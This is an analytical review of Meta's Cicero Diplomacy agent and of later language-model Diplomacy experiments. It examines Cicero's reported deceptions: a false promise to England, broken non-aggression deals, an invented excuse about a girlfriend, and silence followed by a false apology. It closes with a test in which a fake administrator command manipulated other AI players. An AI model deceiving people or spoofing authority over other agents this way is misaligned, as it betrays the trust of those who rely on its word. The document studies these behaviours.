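A program had to extract the proposed moves from 27,665 messages. Annotators first translated 8,878 utterances from human games into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. About half contained no move at all, such as "Lemme think about your idea". The researchers trained a parser on these examples and applied two definitions to its output:

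- A message persuades if the recipient gives an order that the sender suggested and that was missing from the recipient's original plan.
- A message breaks a commitment if the sender promises an order, or agrees to one, and then doesn't give it.

For example, if Germany planned to move to the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden and then attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment.

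| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded about twice as often when the recipient was human. Cicero partly made up for this by sending more messages. Each Cicero sent about 205 per game, compared with about 107 for each person.

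Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, yet people perceived 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. The players were poor judges of honesty in general and recognized only five of the 45 lies that other people told them.

These rates are rough. Experts checked about 4,800 messages and judged that only half of the broken commitments the program had flagged were deceptive. The persuasion measure was more accurate, with 81% of its detections correct. But it counts only changes of plan, so it misses a message that reassures a neighbor who was wondering whether to attack. In Dharna and colleagues' collection, Markus Zijlstra describes apologies for unanswered messages that often persuaded players to keep working with Cicero, and the measure would miss these too. The players also knew about Cicero, so they may have rejected some of its proposals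 because they came from an AI, regardless of the wording.

### How much the wins owed to talk

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as other people did but finished with almost twice as many centers. Its lead in these games therefore can't have come from being more persuasive, which supports Wongkamjan and colleagues' conclusion that Cicero relied on strategy. It may still have needed to talk, because a player who never answers messages is an obvious target for the other six and could do badly even with excellent tactics.

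*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which describes a way for ordinary language models to play the game, goes beyond the 2024 results by suggesting that specialized training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought. That doesn't follow from the 2024 games, because every Cicero that played against people had the full training.

Wongkamjan and colleagues varied Cicero's ability to talk in 180 games without human players. In each game, three Ciceros could send messages and four were silent. The three used ordinary language in a third of the games. In another third, only their messages about game moves got through, and in the rest, the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old games. Sending only messages about moves had the best results, gaining a player about 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% interval, -0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead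 of Russia gained a player 2.8 centers.

This makes a large benefit from talk unlikely when Ciceros play one another, but a gain of 0.9 centers would matter in a game where the average player has fewer than five. Games between Ciceros also can't show how people respond to what Cicero writes.

Bakhtin and colleagues had earlier removed parts of Cicero and tested each version in 280 games against six copies of another agent. The imitation agents in the table send messages and choose orders as a person probably would, but do not plan.

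| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| About four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| No intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent instead of Cicero | 14.3% | 4.5% |

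Against six Ciceros, Cicero performed about four percentage points worse without conversation. Removing the value function from self-play lowered performance by six points, and replacing Cicero with an imitation agent lowered it by almost ten. Strategy therefore mattered more than talk in these games, though talk still helped. Imitation agents mostly responded to how many messages they received, so results against them are weak evidence that talk mattered more.

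The best evidence about talk with people comes from the 2022 league, where Cicero's conversations raised the number of supports that matched a move to 2.6 per game. Diplodocus, which ignores messages, would have managed 1.6 in the same positions. Nobody has measured how much this better coordination added to Cicero's score.

Diplodocus had averaged 26–27% against people in no-press games, about the same as Cicero in full-press. The players and formats differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that Meta's planning methods could produce a lead of this size without conversation. In 2025, *DipLLM* still treated Cicero as the state of the art in no-press games, which don't use its language ability.

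### Cicero as an adviser

Researchers have also separated the effects of Cicero's tactics and talk by offering each to human players as advice. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser called PHOLUS, which suggests the moves and messages Cicero would choose. They ran twelve games with 41 players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. On every turn, each player randomly received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, with equal probability.

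The researchers then estimated how each kind of advice affected the number of centers a player gained or lost that turn, allowing for the player's power and experience. Players did best with both kinds of advice and next best with suggested moves alone. Playing without advice had a slightly negative effect, of about 0.05 centers, and suggested messages alone also had a negative effect.

This supports the view that Cicero's moves are worth more than its messages. The random assignment is a strength because better players couldn't simply choose better advice. But the effects are small, and messages oddly hurt on their own but helped when combined with moves. With only 1,070 player turns, that pattern could be due to chance.

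Players also ignored most of the advice. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% of the moves and 3.4% of the messages. Gu and colleagues found that people often sent their own version of a suggested message, so the acceptance rates may understate how much the messages influenced players.

The move advice reflects conversation as well as tactics. PHOLUS recalculates it whenever the player sends a message, so it includes Cicero's forecasts of how others will act after the conversation. But it sometimes recommended attacking a power that the player wanted as an ally. Some players found the moves short-sighted in complicated positions and complained that the advice neglected cooperation between allies.

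CTRL-D, the lie detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built with Cicero's value function, could provide a third kind of advice by warning players about suspicious offers. But they tested it on recorded messages, not by warning players during games.

### Which parts learned what

Cicero's abilities came from its designers, records of human games, reward from self-play and pretraining on general text. The table shows how each contributed to the main components.

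| Component | Designed | Learned from human games | Learned from reward | Pretrained on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy | Which messages it receives | Which orders people give after talking | Nothing | Yes |
| Planner | The piKL formula, the pairing of players, the λ values | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | No |
| Value function and fast network | The scoring and the penalty for unusual play | Their starting point and the anchor for self-play | Expected scores and likely combinations of orders | No |
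| Dialogue model | The use of intents | How people write | Nothing | Yes |
| Choice of intents | The rule for choosing a proposal | Which orders people discuss | Nothing directly | Yes |
| Nonsense classifiers | The types of damaged message, the thresholds | What real messages look like | Nothing | Yes |
| Message scheduler | The fixed delay, the extra rules for writing | When people choose to write | Nothing | Yes |

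A forecast of whether Germany will keep a truce therefore combines imitation (the anchor policy) with reward (the value function). The researchers wrote the formula that weighs the two and decided which conversations to treat as known to Germany.

Cicero's dialogue model was not trained directly on reward. The copies in self-play exchanged no messages, so the model never learned from whether its messages had worked. Dharna and colleagues describe Cicero as a reinforcement-learning system that learned to exploit the negotiations, which fits its moves better than its messages. Reward affected the messages only through the planner, which chose the intents, and the value filter, which removed some candidate messages.

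The designers also shaped Cicero's dialogue through sample messages and a skill rating. Experts wrote sample opening messages, and the program placed two of them in the conversation history before Cicero wrote its first message of a game. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages written with these samples 73% of the time. The dialogue model also receives a rating from 1 to 5 for the player it is imitating. The researchers always set this to 5 during play so that Cicero would write like the top fifth of players.

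Pretraining's contribution is the least clear. The dialogue model and the anchor policy both later trained on millions of Diplomacy messages, so anything they learned about promises and lies could have come from either stage.

### The argument about hand-crafting

Marcus and Davis admired Cicero but thought its success was little evidence for simply building bigger models. They point out that its designers divided it into many specialized modules before training began. They add that it needed human games, a pretrained language model, thousands of expert judgments of messages, and artificial data sets that targeted particular weaknesses, such as miscounting units. In their view, Cicero "relies quite heavily on hand-crafting" and resembles the rule-based AI of earlier decades more than most recent systems do.

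Marcus and Davis doubt that a system like Cicero would transfer easily. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, could learn to play on a larger Go board with little extra human work, because it learns entirely from self-play. A new Diplomacy map would have no human games to learn from, and Marcus and Davis think Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch. They estimate that people would first have to play another 125,000 games, which is the number Meta had, but nobody has tested how well Cicero would do with fewer.

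Their description of the architecture is accurate, but hand-crafting covers very different kinds of work. The programmers of Diplomat, a negotiating agent from the 1980s, wrote rules for judging whether an ally would keep a deal. Cicero's designers wrote a procedure for making that judgment, called piKL, and left its numbers to be learned. piKL is also fairly general, since researchers have used it in chess, Go and the card game Hanabi, while Cicero's list of about 100 forbidden words and phrases would be useless almost anywhere else.

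Marcus and Davis also note that human players presumably have thoughts such as "France thinks that Belgium is moving to Holland", and that Cicero succeeds without directly representing such thoughts. This is mostly right, but the researchers did build a limited representation of beliefs into Cicero's pairwise forecasts and value filter.

### Why self-play needed human games

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the dependence on human data to a problem they had seen with DORA, which learned conventions through self-play that people don't share. They write that this can happen in a game that requires cooperation, even with unlimited computing power.

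Language makes the problem worse. Two agents that learn to negotiate only from their scores might come to use "blue" to request support into Burgundy. If both respond to it correctly, they earn as much as they would by speaking English, so training for reward doesn't favor English. In earlier negotiation experiments that Bakhtin and colleagues cite, agents trained by self-play did well at their task but developed language that people couldn't interpret. Training with a wide variety of partners has helped agents cooperate with people in simpler games, but Bakhtin and colleagues doubt it would be enough here because there are so many possible languages.

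This is a strong argument for using human data to learn the language, but a weaker one about how much is needed or whether every component needs it. The value function, for instance, uses no language. The researchers kept it close to human play because DORA had done badly with people, but they didn't train a version of Cicero with a value function from unrestricted self-play and test it in full-press games.

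### Comparisons nobody has made

The versions of Cicero with parts removed all played against other programs. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that many more tests with people would have been "logistically difficult and impractical". As a result, no published experiment appears to have entered a silent Cicero in full-press games against people, which would be the most direct way to measure how much its conversations helped. Nor has anyone reported how well Cicero plays against people when it has no intents, or when its dialogue model had no pretraining on general text.

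Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a partial version of the first experiment, with five to ten more games in which Cicero could tell people about moves and little else, to see whether it still won about as often. Their paper includes no results from these games. Even if Cicero had won most of them, so few games could have ruled out a large benefit from the rest of its conversation, but not a smaller one.

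## Cicero's reported deceptions and what they show

Cicero's developers described it as an honest player of a game in which people often lie. Researchers who later reviewed its conversations called it "an expert liar". The two groups disagree about what was happening inside Cicero when it sent misleading messages and about what counts as deception.

### What the developers claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, made a stronger claim on Twitter in 2022, writing that they had designed Cicero to "never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". Because of the word "currently", the second claim covers only Cicero's plan when it sends a message, not what it does at the end of the turn.

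The team made the same distinction in its Reddit Q&A. A developer posting as MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero may change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". In the same thread, Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, wrote that Cicero lied only "by accident". Goff, who had watched its plans during games, said it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

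Goff also told Vice, in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that Cicero didn't volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly. He said it had learned this "on its own", which doesn't fit the published design very well. The developers programmed the filter that removes messages that would hurt Cicero's position, and Cicero's timing in sending messages came mostly from human games and from rules they added.

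Lewis's statement is also too strong, even if it applies only to the moment when Cicero sent a message. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, and the filter meant to catch them missed seven of the 20 such messages in its calibration test.

### The plot against England

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) survey many kinds of AI system in *AI Deception*, but their project began as a critique of Meta's claims about Cicero. They argue that to make an honest commitment, a speaker has to mean it at the time and then keep it. Lewis's statement covers only the first requirement. Park and colleagues searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that Cicero had failed to meet either one.

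The survey's main example, which Park and O'Gara (2023) describe in a summary, comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed to do it. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea", which England happily accepted. Cicero then told Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

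The survey's two versions describe the promise differently. According to the 2023 preprint, Cicero told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. In the 2024 version, published in *Patterns*, Park and colleagues write that Cicero promised to support England's move from the North Sea to Belgium, but attacked England in Belgium at the end of the turn. Both versions may describe the same words. Diplomacy players often call a unit by the name of its province, so "support the North Sea" can mean supporting the fleet there, wherever it is going.

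Whether Cicero lied depends partly on what it promised. A promise to defend the North Sea contradicts a plan to help Germany take it, but a promise to help the English fleet into Belgium does not, because Germany could move into the sea once the fleet left. In the second case, Cicero's message could have been accurate about its own orders while leaving out the German fleet following behind.

Park and colleagues call the exchange premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it agreed with Germany to betray England before it approached England. This argument would be very hard to answer if a person had written the messages, but Cicero recalculates its plan with every message. Its agreement with Germany affects the new plan only by making some orders look more likely than others, so the sequence of its messages doesn't show when it formed each plan.

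The published design allows several explanations:

- Cicero's plan may have changed more than once. It could have planned to attack England while talking to Germany, switched to supporting England during their conversation, and then switched back. In the fast games, a separate machine ran each conversation, so England could also have received a promise based on a plan that was already out of date.
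- Cicero may have planned for some time to support the fleet into Belgium while Germany took the North Sea, and decided to attack Belgium only later in the turn.
- The language model may have written a false promise even though the plan it received was to attack, and the filter may have missed the contradiction.

The last explanation is plausible because the language model's training data could label a friendly message with an attack its sender was planning. The researchers designed the labeling to avoid this for explicit promises, but their method may not always have worked.

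The message to Germany is the most striking of the reported messages because it describes England's mistaken belief. The planner can't have specified this, since an intent contains only orders. The language model must have composed it from the conversations. Its input included everything Cicero had exchanged with the other six players, including the promise and England's happy reply.

A German player would naturally take "England thinks I'm supporting him" to mean that the support was fake, though the sentence would have been true even if Cicero still planned to support England. The message also makes an innocent change of plan a less convincing explanation, since Cicero had probably returned to the attack by the time it wrote this. Under all these explanations, Cicero encouraged England to rely on it without mentioning an agreement with Germany that was in its input. The messages alone don't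 show whether the promise was false when Cicero sent it.

Cicero went on to win this game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The supplement to the journal version of the survey includes two more examples of premeditated deception.

### Broken agreements

The survey's example of betrayal comes from the same game. Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both would keep their units out of. It then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England.

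In another game, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, but attacked anyway. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that, "to be honest", it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, drew attention to the exchange on Twitter soon after Meta announced Cicero.

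A change of plan is enough to explain both cases. This is an inference that only a record of Cicero's plans could confirm, but the design makes such betrayals likely. Cicero gives only a small bonus to orders that fit what it has said, so a slightly better attack can outweigh a promise. Its planner also mostly leaves out how breaking a promise could hurt Cicero later.

Cicero could therefore have meant every promise in Goff's sense and still have broken many of them. The developers could foresee this and said openly that it might change its mind. "Never intentionally backstab" is defensible if it means that no part of Cicero plans a betrayal and then uses a promise to prepare for it. The phrase would mislead anyone who took it to mean that Cicero's allies were safe. A person who drops agreements whenever they get a slightly better offer may be sincere each time, but most people would soon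 stop calling them honest.

Park and colleagues describe the reply to Russia as Cicero explaining its deception, but it may not be a real explanation. The planner forecasts Russia's orders and may well have predicted an attack on Austria. But the language model receives only the planned orders, without the forecasts or scores behind them. It had to infer a reason from the board and the conversation, and it generated something a human playing Austria might have said.

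### The phone call

Meta's infrastructure failed for ten minutes while Cicero was playing France in one game. When Cicero came back, another player asked where it had been, and it answered, "I am on the phone with my gf." Emily Dinan, another of the developers, posted the exchange, apparently because she found it funny.

Cicero's plans are lists of orders, so no plan can have called for the mention of a girlfriend. The language model's input includes the number of seconds since the last message, so it could detect the long gap it was asked about, but it had no information about the failure. People who disappear from online games often give a personal reason. The model had learned from human games to invent such details, and this one got past the developers' list of blocked phrases.

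Imitation is still an inference for this particular message, but the tendency is documented, and the planner had no means of supplying the content.

Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a human being with a girlfriend. In an appendix to the preprint, they go further and attribute the message to the goal of winning the game by building trust. Another possibility is that Cicero was copying people. Nobody appears to have counted its excuses to test these explanations. If Cicero invented excuses in order to win, it should have done so more often when it needed the other player's help. If it was copying people, it should have made excuses about as often as people do in similar conversations, whether or not the excuses helped it.

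Meta did not dispute the survey's account. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily in May 2024, the company said that Cicero was "purely a research project" with models trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products. This statement addressed Meta's plans for Cicero but did not explain the messages to England. The developers made their remarks about accidental lies before the survey appeared.

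### Silence, then an apology

In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a less direct way it misled people. When Cicero planned to stab a player, or to do something else they would dislike, it would stop writing to them. It sometimes did the same to an ally who had rejected its plan and proposed one that was worse for Cicero.

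If Cicero was still working with the player, it quite often began the next turn with a message like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't try it several times on the same person. The player often treated the move as an understandable mistake, which let Cicero keep both the ally and its gains.

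According to Zijlstra, Cicero went silent because it generated messages that were honest about its plan, and the filter for strategic value rejected them all. This doesn't quite match the published design, in which the value filter always keeps five of the eight messages it compares. Zijlstra may be describing a different version of Cicero or treating several filters as one.

The other filters could have caused the silence. In Cicero's games with people, the nonsense classifiers rejected 53% of messages and the check against the plan rejected 19%. If the two are independent, about 38% of messages pass both, and the chance of eight rejections in a row is about 2%. But the filters may well reject more messages when Cicero is planning an attack, because the language model had few examples of people talking honestly to their victims. If the filters reject 85% of messages in such a conversation,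 the chance of eight rejections in a row rises to about 27%.

The message scheduler, which learned from people when to stop writing, is another possible cause. The developers also set its threshold by hand, using 59 situations in which Cicero had received a message and annotators had marked whether it should reply or ignore the message. At that threshold, Cicero had to reply unless the scheduler estimated at least a 75% chance that no further message would follow. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it may be better not to answer a player who is aggressive or "suggests an undesirable plan". This closely resembles Zijlstra's case of the ally with a worse proposal.

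Zijlstra knew the system and watched it play, so his account is good evidence that Cicero stopped sending messages in these situations. His explanation of why it stopped is harder to accept as it stands, and the cause may have differed from case to case.

He is more tentative about the apology, which he says Cicero made "presumably" because people often say such things after failing to answer. This seems right, since the language model's input included the unanswered message and the time that had passed, and human players in that position apologize.

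The apology was probably a more definite falsehood than the story about being on the phone with a girlfriend. Cicero had no information about why its servers had failed, so nothing inside it contradicted that story. But its planner runs again whenever a message arrives. Unless the message came too late, Cicero had processed it and kept its orders anyway. It was therefore wrong to say that it hadn't seen the message and would have acted differently if it had.

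Cicero can't have planned both its silence before the attack and its later claim to have missed the message, because its planner considers the effect of dialogue on the current turn only, and the apology came a turn later. A human player who did the same would probably have planned both steps. The value filter may still have favored the apology over blunter messages, because an apology makes the other player more likely to cooperate.

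### What counts as deception

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition deliberately does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. They argue that, for reducing risk, it is enough to ask whether a pattern of behavior would count as deceptive in a human.

By contrast, the traditional definition of lying, which they take from the philosopher James Edwin Mahon, is saying something one believes is false with the intention that the listener believe it is true. The philosopher Roy Sorensen has proposed a broader definition, on which lying is "just asserting what one does not believe".

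The table sets out how the reported cases bear on these definitions.

| Case | Did it mislead another player? | Could it have helped Cicero? | Did Cicero's own data contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to England | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Demilitarized zone | Yes, once Cicero turned to Germany | Yes | Probably not at first |
| Agreement with Russia | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Phone call | Probably | A little | No |
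| Silence before an attack | Sometimes | Yes | Cicero asserted nothing |
| Apology for a missed message | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most cases |

The behavioral definition depends on the two middle columns and on whether the pattern is systematic. In the journal version, Park and colleagues concede that "systematic" is subjective and that they use their definition more as a guide than a strict standard. If "systematic" means "frequent", their examples can't establish that the pattern is systematic, because they found the examples by looking for deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who measured broken commitments, call Cicero "less deceptive" than human players.

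But the preprint's appendix suggests a different meaning. The false beliefs must not be a coincidence, and must be connected with an outcome that the system's training or design promotes. A system that rarely deceives could still meet this condition. The promise to England and the broken agreements seem to meet it, because Cicero's planner optimizes for a higher score, other players relied on what Cicero had told them, and Cicero attacked when that was to its advantage.

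The phone call excuse is harder to classify under Park and colleagues' definition of deception. They say that they are not concerned with confabulation, meaning false statements that a chatbot makes up without manipulating anybody, and the girlfriend looks very much like a confabulation. In the preprint, they list imitating text among the outcomes other than truth that a deceptive system may pursue, so the excuse could qualify on that ground. The journal version replaces imitation with "other strategic goals". Under that wording, the excuse qualifies only if Cicero's pursuit of a higher score contributed to it, and there is little evidence that it did.

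Under the traditional definition, the late apology is the best candidate for a lie because it is the only reported statement that was probably false according to information Cicero had at the time. But the definition also requires that Cicero made the statement because it would be believed. Silence asserts nothing, so it can't be a lie under either definition of lying, though it can deceive in the behavioral sense if the other player takes it for a slow reply. Under Sorensen's definition, the statement about the phone call may be a lie because Cicero had no belief on the subject, provided that Cicero can assert things.

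### Did Cicero deceive on purpose?

The case for deliberate deception is strongest for the plot against England. It requires showing that Cicero can have beliefs and goals, that its promise was false when Cicero sent it, that Cicero represented the promise's effect on England, and that it sent the promise because of that effect.

Some critics would reject the argument because they think it is a mistake to attribute beliefs or goals to a program. Park and colleagues reply with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of, so a system has a goal if the goal helps explain what the system does. Other philosophers require more, including internal states that can be true or false and that cause behavior. Cicero meets even this stricter standard fairly well, at least in choosing its moves, because its forecast that Germany will attack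 can be wrong and changes its orders. The objection is therefore not strong in Cicero's case. It is harder to tell whether these states played any part in the false promise.

The promise may well have been false when Cicero sent it, but this has not been established. Park and colleagues infer that it was false from the order of the messages, and the later remark to Germany supports them. However, Cicero could have planned to support England in between. Goff's testimony generally favors this explanation, but he was describing what he had seen across many games, and no one has published Cicero's plans for this turn. Without those plans, it is also unsafe to assume, as Goff does, that it must have been an accident.

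There is better evidence that Cicero represented the effect on England. The value filter forecasts how a message would change England's orders, using a rough stand-in for what England expects of France. The line about what England thinks shows that the language model could put such a belief into words. However, the filter acts in only a minority of cases, and the language model could have written the line by copying people who boast to their allies. Cicero may therefore have predicted England's reaction without using that prediction to choose what to say.

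The argument is weakest on the claim that Cicero sent the promise because England would believe it. Only the value filter evaluates messages by their effect on the listener, and it has little influence on the choice. If the promise was one of eight candidates, it had a one-in-eight chance of being sent before filtering. If the filter acted and the promise survived, that chance rose to one in five. The check against the plan worked against sending the promise, since it was built to discard false ones.

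A defender of the argument could give a better reply, which Park and colleagues do not use. When Cicero writes to England, its intent also includes plausible English orders that would benefit Cicero. Suppose Cicero planned to attack and Germany was about to enter the North Sea. The most useful English order might then be to move the fleet out. The planner would put that move into the intent, and the language model would write what people write when they want a neighbor to move. That might well include an offer of support.

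If this happened, Cicero's pursuit of a higher score led fairly directly to a message that lured England out of position. That comes closer to acting on purpose than anything in the phone call or the late apology. But the planner would have chosen only what England should do, and the falsehood would have come from the language model, which could have expressed the same intent by asking England to move to Belgium without promising anything. Cicero would have been trying to get England to move, in the sense that it tries to do anything, but it would not have chosen to do so by creating a false belief.

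Whether Cicero deceives on purpose may depend on how the whole system behaves rather than on its separate parts, since people's intentions also come out of many processes, none of which intends anything. This suggests a test. If the whole system deceives on purpose, it should make fewer false statements to players who won't believe them or whose beliefs don't affect its score. If it makes just as many, the human games it learned from better explain them.

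On the present evidence, Cicero misled people in ways that helped its score, which meets the behavioral definition of deception. The evidence doesn't show that it chose falsehoods because people would believe them.

### What a record of its plans would settle

Meta released messages from the England game, and Park and colleagues base their argument on what Cicero wrote and then did. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing the intent behind each message and having a record of how the filters handled it.

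| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Cicero's planned orders when it made the promise to England | A planned attack would make the promise false when sent. Planned support would mean that Cicero changed its plan afterwards. |
| The English orders in the same intent | If Cicero planned to attack and the intent had England leaving the North Sea, the planner was looking for a way to draw the fleet out. |
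| Candidate messages and their value scores | These would show whether the filter acted at all, and whether it favored the promise over more open messages. |
| Forecasts for Russia before Austria's attack | Cicero's explanation to Russia was accurate only if it really expected a stab. |
| The scheduler's decisions and each filter's rejections | These would show why Cicero went silent, and whether Zijlstra's explanation is right. |

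If the original records no longer exist, researchers could still learn a good deal by running Cicero again. Meta published the code, and Wongkamjan and colleagues have since run the agent in their own games. A researcher could load the England game at the moment of the promise, with the messages sent so far, and run the planner a hundred times, since its sampling makes each run slightly different. If Cicero planned to attack in 95 of the runs, it would be hard to believe the promise was sincere. If it planned to attack in about half, an honest change of plan would be believable.

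The excuses would be easier to study because a researcher wouldn't need to reconstruct a particular game. The researcher could give Cicero many conversations in which it had failed to answer a message, have it write the opening of the next turn with the value filter on and then off, and count the false excuses. If the counts were similar, imitation would be enough to produce the excuses. A large drop with the filter off would mean that Cicero sent them partly because of their effect on other players.

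Neither the records nor the reruns would show what the language model itself represented when it wrote that England thought France was supporting it. Cicero's plan and filter scores are numbers that the designers defined and can print out, but anything the language model had learned about belief would be spread through the activity of a large network. A researcher would have to train a probe to detect from that activity whether England had been deceived, using conversations in which the same promise was sometimes kept and sometimes broken. The researcher would then have to alter that information in the network and see whether the messages to Germany changed.

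## General-purpose language models as Diplomacy players

Cicero's planner computed its forecasts and orders numerically, and its language model only wrote the messages. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, can play Diplomacy without a planner. A program describes the board to it in text, and the model answers with messages and orders. It has no value function, anchor policy or table of probabilities for other players' moves. Its predictions about them must come from its general training, the prompt or notes it wrote earlier in the game, and nobody can inspect a prediction unless the model writes it down.

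In June 2025 the media company Every had a dozen general-purpose language models play Diplomacy against each other, partly to see whether assistants built to be helpful would keep their word. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* reports dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours, which people could watch on Twitch. The games became known for the deceptions of OpenAI's o3 and for Claude's preference for peace over winning. But with a dozen models sharing seven seats, anecdotes can't show whether a model's behavior came from its habits or from its position on the board, its opponents and its luck.

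### The board as text

*Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Alexander Duffy, Samuel Paech and colleagues, describes a harness, software that gives a model the state of the game and collects its replies. The harness lets any language model play full-press games without extra training. Even models with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, can finish a game for about a dollar.

The harness does some of the map-reading for the model. For an Italian army in Venice, it lists the neighboring provinces, the nearest foreign unit (an Austrian fleet in Trieste) and the shortest path to each nearby center that Italy doesn't own. It also lists legal orders, because models often write illegal ones. The game engine still rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders.

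Models negotiate in rounds, all sending messages at the same time, either privately or to everyone. Afterwards, each model labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally, and writes an entry in a private diary. Its later prompts include the labels and recent diary entries, so a betrayal by Turkey can affect how the model treats Turkey for several game years. SearchBot and Diplodocus could not take past betrayals into account in this way.

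### How much intention modeling the prompt supplies

The appendix to *Democratizing Diplomacy* contains the prompts given to the model. After negotiating, the model has to summarize the agreements the players made and state its intents for the turn, including "whether you intend to fulfil them".

This question presents breaking an agreement as an ordinary option, and the model has to decide every turn. A diary entry that plans a betrayal is therefore weak evidence that the model would have considered betrayal without being asked. The standard instructions also set world domination as the goal and tell the model to expand aggressively. The prompt variants that Duffy and colleagues compared changed the advice about attacking, holding and support orders, so they don't show how models would behave without the question about keeping agreements.

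The same prompt requires the model to say much less about other players. It picks one of five labels for Germany, but doesn't have to forecast Germany's orders or describe what Germany wants or believes about France. Researchers could test the model's beliefs by also asking France which label Germany has given it and comparing the answer with Germany's actual label, which the harness already stores. Duffy and colleagues instead measured how often two powers gave each other the same label. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek matched the other side 60–70% of the time, while GPT-4o chose the less friendly label in over 40% of cases. A mismatch could mean that GPT-4o misjudged its neighbors, or that it knew they were friendly but didn't reciprocate.

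*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (October 2026) tests forecasts more directly. Its benchmark reconstructs what one player could have known at a given moment of a Diplomacy game and measures how well a language model predicts what happens next. It treats the players' intentions as the hidden part of the game's state.

### Which models score well

For their main comparison, Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games stopped in 1925 at the latest. The score is

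years survived + centers at the end + years left over after an outright win,

and the published figures imply that years count from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with 8 centers gets 33. One that wins with 18 centers in 1915 gets 25 + 18 + 10, or 53.

| Model playing France | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
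| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The models' Diplomacy scores correlate fairly well (0.65) with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. General ability seems to carry over to Diplomacy, at least against six weak opponents.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Playing France, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with the standard prompt and 9 of 10 with one that told it, in capital letters, that holding never wins. The same prompt cut Mistral-Small's share of hold orders from 58.9% to 24.1%. A low score may therefore reflect passive play as much as poor judgment of other players.

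Duffy and colleagues noticed that other powers stayed friendlier to o3 than to Kimi-K2, and wondered whether these good relations made o3 less likely to take its allies' centers. When they ran the two models again without messages, the gap between them grew from 0.65 points to 3.1, which fits the idea. But the increase of about 2.5 points has a standard error of roughly 2.8, because the gap in games with messages is so uncertain, and it could easily be chance.

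All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists some later models. Gemini 3 Pro is first at 60%, and no other model scores higher than o3, which still has 58%. The percentage is undefined, so the ranking is hard to use.

### Replaying a single turn

Full games are expensive and their results vary a lot, so Duffy and colleagues also use a method they call Critical State Analysis. They save one position, change something about it and replay the same turn dozens of times. This uses about one eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need.

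The researchers studied persuasion using a saved position in which every other power considers Turkey an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by one prescribed method. After a single turn of negotiation, they counted how often a power raised its rating of Turkey above "enemy". Mistral-Small played all the other powers, and the researchers ran 20 trials of each method with each of three models playing Turkey.

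Reasoned argument and appeals to fairness or empathy had very little effect. Lies worked 11% of the time, and sincere apologies also did clearly better than argument. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey and reply "Yes, my liege" worked 31% of the time and shifted the labels further.

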